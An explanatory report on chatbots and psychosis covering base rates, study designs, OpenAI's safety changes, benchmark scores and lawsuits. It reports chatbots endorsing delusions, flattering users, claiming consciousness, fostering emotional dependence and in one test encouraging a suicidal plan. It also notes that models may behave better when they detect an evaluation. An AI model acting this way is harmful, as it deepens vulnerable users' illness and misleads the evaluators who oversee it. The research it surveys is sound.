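Even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis, about 216,000 ChatGPT users would have a first episode each year, or more than 4,000 every week.

The figure is rough. Jongsma and colleagues give a margin of error of 22.0 to 31.7 for the pooled rate, which corresponds to between 176,000 and 254,000 cases. Most of their studies were European, and rates differ greatly between places. An earlier study found six cases per 100,000 people a year in Santiago, Spain, and 46 in Paris, with the highest rates among men aged 18 to 24 (reported in Healio, 2017). If ChatGPT's users are younger than the general population, the expected number would be higher.

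Many of these people would also have confided in a chatbot shortly before they became ill. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, used generative AI for mental health advice. Young people with frightening new symptoms may be especially likely to ask a chatbot for advice.

If one in a thousand of the 216,000 left long transcripts and had relatives willing to talk about them, there would be 216 such cases a year by coincidence. That is not far short of the almost 300 the Human Line Project has documented. The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. Better evidence comes from what a chatbot wrote to a particular person and whether it did so before or after the delusion took hold.

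OpenAI's 0.07% is not obviously high either. The share of people who have an illness at any one time is roughly the yearly rate of new cases multiplied by the illness's average duration. With 27 new cases of psychotic illness per 100,000 people a year and an average duration of three years, about 0.08% of people would have a psychotic illness at any time. Not all of them would use ChatGPT or show symptoms in a given week, but many psychotic illnesses last longer than three years.

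### The charge of moral panic

David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, dismissed the idea of AI psychosis on an episode of the podcast All-In released on 15 August 2025. According to Gizmodo, he compared it to "the moral panic that was created over social media" and asked whether the problem was people doing too much research. The remark was flippant, but the argument has some force because newspapers report the most striking cases, readers don't know how many would have occurred without chatbots, and Torous did not see a wave of patients.

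However, a harmful effect could be far too small for a clinic to notice and still affect thousands of people. The next table shows what hypothetical increases in the risk of a first episode would mean for ChatGPT's users and for the Central Denmark Region's 1.4 million or so inhabitants if they all used a chatbot.

| Increase in risk | Extra first episodes a year among 800 million users | Extra first episodes a year in the Danish region |
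|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,800 | 19 |
| 20% | 43,200 | 76 |
| 100% | 216,000 | 378 |

About 378 first episodes would occur in the region in an ordinary year, and chance alone typically moves such a number up or down by about 19. A 5% increase would add about the same number, so it would be indistinguishable from that variation. Torous's experience is evidence against a doubling of risk, but not against an effect of this size.

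Alexander's strict estimate falls in the same range. If 1 in 100,000 users became psychotic each year because of a chatbot, that would be 8,000 people, or about 4% more first episodes than usual.

This reply shows that a small effect would matter, but the true increase could be zero. Chatbots might prevent some episodes by persuading people to see a doctor early, and the Danish records suggest that some patients find them useful. But new cases are only part of the possible harm. In most of the Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot had apparently worsened existing symptoms, and a count of first episodes doesn't include relapses that a chatbot makes longer or more dangerous.

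The moral-panic argument is therefore strongest against claims of an epidemic and weaker against Østergaard's claim that chatbots are risky for people who are already ill or becoming ill.

### What it would take to measure the added risk

Shah and Morrin call for studies that follow whole populations over time, and Bergson and colleagues want future studies to include chat logs. Both kinds of study would have to identify psychosis the same way in everyone, whether or not a chatbot was mentioned. Searching medical notes for "ChatGPT" can't do this, because it finds ill people who used chatbots but misses ill people who didn't and users who stayed well.

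Chatting through the night can be an early sign of illness, so researchers would also need dated records of chatbot use from well before the first symptoms, along with information about sleep, drug use, isolation and family history.

Such a study would also have to be very large. By the formula used earlier for A/B tests, a year-long comparison of heavy users with similar non-users would need about 87,000 people in each group to detect a doubling of risk, 1.6 million to detect a 20% increase, and 24 million to detect a 5% increase.

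Starting from the patients would be cheaper. Researchers could compare the earlier chat logs of people in a first episode with those of healthy people of the same age from the same area. If 10% of the healthy group and 15% of the patients had been heavy users before any symptoms appeared, about 680 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference, though it would still be only a correlation.

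A randomised trial could avoid that problem by recruiting people who have already had an episode. An ethics board might approve a trial in which half the participants receive ordinary care and half also receive help limiting their chatbot use. Relapse is much more common than a first episode. If 36% of patients relapsed within a year under ordinary care and 30% with the extra help, about 960 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The trial would test the kind of harm that appeared most often in the Vanderbilt records, but it would not show whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

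## Changes to training, testing and release since 2025, and their effects

Developers began changing their chatbots long before anyone knew how much harm the chatbots did. OpenAI has published a lot about its changes, partly because its April 2025 update failed so publicly. Most of the evidence that such changes worked comes from scoring chatbots' replies, often to simulated users. It shows that some newer models respond much better to deluded or distressed people, but rarely whether users end up better off.

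### New rules for launches and feedback

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

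These rules address what went wrong in April, when OpenAI put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts. But the post sets no passing score for sycophancy, and OpenAI does not appear to have named an update that it held back for this reason. This is weak evidence that it held none back, since a company could drop a flattering version without announcing it. OpenAI promised its opt-in testing phase only "in some cases" and seems to have published no results from it.

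OpenAI had also said in April that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using their feedback. Like other delayed ratings, this signal could still miss false beliefs and dependence, because users may be satisfied with both. Unless OpenAI explains how it measures long-term satisfaction, outsiders can't tell how much the measure differs from a count of return visits.

### GPT-5 and the return to a warmer manner

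GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models that October. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at identifying mental health problems and gave advice suited to each condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

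The weakness in long conversations could be serious. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation from September 2025 in which a researcher played a depressed and withdrawn man called Lee, using GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Over the 116 turns, the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious, and helped Lee keep a log of evidence that the world was a simulation. The researcher was deliberately steering the conversation, so the case doesn't show how often this happened to real users.

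OpenAI updated the model on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of replies that complied with the company's policies before and after, as judged by other AI models:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
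| Self-harm, user's intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The gains on the first two tests are very large, but OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. As the company notes, the low August scores therefore don't reflect how the models perform in ordinary conversations. Tests of this kind are also a good way to check whether a developer has fixed old failures, but they often miss new ones.

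Some users called the new model colder and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Bringing back GPT-4o's style could relieve the distress of users who had become emotionally dependent, but it could also prolong their dependence. Other users may simply have preferred that style.

By mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Users could now choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, but had apparently paused that plan by April 2026, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*.

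In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" inside OpenAI. He wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report what engineers changed in response. OpenAI could meet this goal by making the chatbot more useful, but the memo shows that the company was again under pressure to value return visits, six months after it had blamed itself for focusing on short-term feedback.

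GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 gave researchers a chance to study its most devoted users before and after they lost it, and to compare them with similar users of other models. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

### Break reminders and distress detection

ChatGPT now encourages users to take a break during long sessions. These reminders might interrupt all-night conversations like the one that preceded Ms. A's first episode, or users might dismiss them and carry on. OpenAI could measure their effect by randomly assigning reminders and recording when people stop for the night, but it doesn't appear to have published such a test.

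The company also searches conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents if a child seems to be planning either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a further safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. It also reports large gains on tests in which no single message reveals the danger, the kind of case where Vasan had identified a weakness. For users it believes to be under 18, OpenAI also trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

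Detection might help with delusions too. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), researchers kept a running score of the delusional language in a user's messages and used it to adjust the chatbot's replies. This substantially reduced the escalation they saw without the adjustment. The false alarms discussed earlier would still be a problem in a real product.

### Role-play with simulated users

Outside researchers began comparing models in 2025 by having one AI play a user who is losing touch with reality. In a small set of tests that August, Grok 4 played nine such characters, sent 12 messages to each of 11 models and graded the replies. DeepSeek-V3 did worst and encouraged one character's apparently suicidal plan. GPT-5 did clearly better than GPT-4o, and Kimi K2 rejected delusions most bluntly.

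Bluntness raised a model's score for pushing back, but the tests also drew on a therapy manual that advises against confronting patients directly. A reader of the results suggested that Kimi K2 was less agreeable because its developers had used little human feedback and relied more on tasks with checkable answers. The models differ in too many other ways to tell whether this was the reason, and in Yang and colleagues' study OLMo 3 became more sycophantic during training on such tasks.

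Rankings also depend on the kind of user being simulated. Claude Sonnet 4 did well with these nine characters, most of whom were under obvious stress, but poorly on Spiral-Bench, where the simulated user is curious and overexcited. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 scored above 86 points on that test, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored only 22.4. A developer who tested with only one kind of simulated user could easily get a misleadingly good result.

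Most researchers test chatbots through an API, a connection for software developers, instead of the website or app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* describes 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, split between the API and the ChatGPT website. Results differed substantially between the two, and the same API model also behaved differently two months later. On the website, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, so the improvement was not confined to the API.

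### The same long conversation, continued by five models

Nicholls and colleagues used Lee's conversation to test five models through the API in December 2025. They ran each model with none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116, presenting the chatbot's side as the model's own earlier replies. They then sent messages, including one about stopping psychiatric medication. Anthropic has described a similar method in its own safety testing.

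Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 on four kinds of risky behaviour, such as accepting a delusion as true, and four kinds of protective behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. The table shows the averages.

| Model | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
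| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

The gap between the models widened as conversations grew longer. GPT-4o's risk score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, while Claude and GPT-5.2 became more protective. They often used the relationship they had built with Lee to persuade him to seek help, and took responsibility for earlier replies that had misled him.

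GPT-4o was the least warm of the five and flattered Lee only mildly, but it readily accepted his delusions. A release test that measured only praise could have missed this more dangerous behaviour. The scores are for the original GPT-4o and don't show how the more sycophantic versions from 2025 would have done.

GPT-5.2 came out two months after OpenAI's return to friendlier personalities, so its result is some evidence that the change didn't bring back GPT-4o's acceptance of delusions. But the researchers tested only the default version, not the selectable personalities. Nicholls told 404 Media that the progress at OpenAI and Anthropic shows safer chatbots are feasible. He added that features designed to increase intimacy could still raise the risk, because people may trust a chatbot more if they are attached to it.

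The study uses only one conversation and usually one reply per message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also objects that the conversation was loosely scripted and that AI was not part of the delusion. The second objection seems overstated, since by the end Lee's chatbot claimed to be conscious and had become his partner in investigating the simulation.

### Replaying real conversations

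*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who reported psychological harm. Most came from the chat logs described earlier. Each excerpt has up to 20 messages. The model under test replies to each of the user's messages in turn, given the original conversation up to that point, and GPT-5.1 judges whether the reply shows a given behaviour. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

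| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

Each column uses excerpts chosen for that behaviour. The last column gives a percentage of all replies in its excerpts, including replies to messages that may not have called for a warning, so GPT-5.4's 70% doesn't mean that it ignored 30% of suicidal messages.

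The original chatbots' 85.4% rate of endorsing delusions is a poor baseline, because the researchers picked excerpts in which those chatbots had behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when it answered the same messages again, its rate was 36.7%. That is a fairer baseline for GPT-5.4, and the improvement is still very large. Differences in the original product, such as its memory of the user, may also explain part of the gap between the two rates.

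GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo. This fits the view that something in GPT-4o's development made it more agreeable, but doesn't show that ratings were responsible.

Even a low rate can add up in a long conversation. If a model endorses a delusion in a share $p$ of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one endorsement in $n$ replies is

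$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - 0.988^{100} \approx 70\%$$

for GPT-5.4's rate and 100 replies. Real replies aren't independent, and most conversations are nothing like these excerpts, so this is not an estimate for ordinary users. It does show why someone who chats for hours needs a much more reliable model than someone who asks a single question.

Longer context made GPT-5.4 less safe. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages also increased delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and relationship-seeking by about six, after the researchers adjusted for how the chatbot had behaved in those messages. Flattery didn't measurably change.

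By contrast, Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation grew longer. This may be because Lee's conversation escalated steadily, giving the model more and more evidence that he was ill. The same evidence may be much less obvious in hundreds of messages from a real person's life. If so, the real conversations are a better guide to how a safeguard will perform.

### Models from later in 2026

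Models available in autumn 2026 still behaved in unwanted ways in tests with simulated users. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in conversations of up to six turns. When a conversation tested for a behaviour that might encourage emotional dependence, such as expressing love or undermining the user's other relationships, the models avoided it only 35% of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at about 60%.

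In one conversation, a user complained that their sister hadn't listened. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but under pressure it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

These results probably make ordinary use look worse than it is. The simulated users had instructions to persist, and experts judged that 71% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Models almost always invited further conversation, but these invitations may include harmless offers of more help. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested and came second overall, although outside experts agreed with its verdicts in 83% of the cases they reviewed.

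Grok 4.6 came second best of the ten on psychological harms in general, but earlier Grok models had done worst in the studies by Nicholls and Moore and their colleagues. The newer model may be safer, or it may do better in short conversations that mostly concern other problems.

The models claimed to have personal feelings about simulated teenagers more often than about adults. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra does better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among under-18s, but OpenAI tested the model with protections for teenagers on. Those protections depend on the company knowing or correctly guessing the user's age.

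### What scores for replies leave out

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI cautions that Astra's good results on its alignment tests, such as those for staying within authorised limits, don't establish that the model is reliable everywhere, partly because it may detect the evaluation. The same could happen in mental health tests. Moore and colleagues replaced real names with invented ones, sometimes with professional titles, and suspect that these looked out of place in casual chats.

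Their method also leaves out how the user would have responded to the new reply. A frank answer might have ended a delusional spiral or sent the person to a more agreeable chatbot. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, large differences in the chatbots' relationship-seeking and sycophancy had no measurable effect on average emotional health. Better replies may therefore do little for the average user's wellbeing, even if they prevent rare cases of severe harm.

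A developer would learn more from an A/B test that also tracked users' distress, sleep and contact with other people. The comparisons published so far can't show which change in training made the replies safer, because OpenAI altered several things between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

### Lawsuits, inquiries and laws

Most action by public authorities has concerned safeguards and what companies tell their customers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

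The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked seven companies in September 2025 how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate inquiry into possible consumer protection violations. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to significant changes in the design of its models.

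California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is an AI and that they should take a break. The law doesn't restrict training on users' approval or require a sycophancy test before release.

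Moore and colleagues note that in December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". In June 2026, attorneys general subpoenaed records from OpenAI that could show how the company weighed sycophancy against user retention when it chose which models to release.
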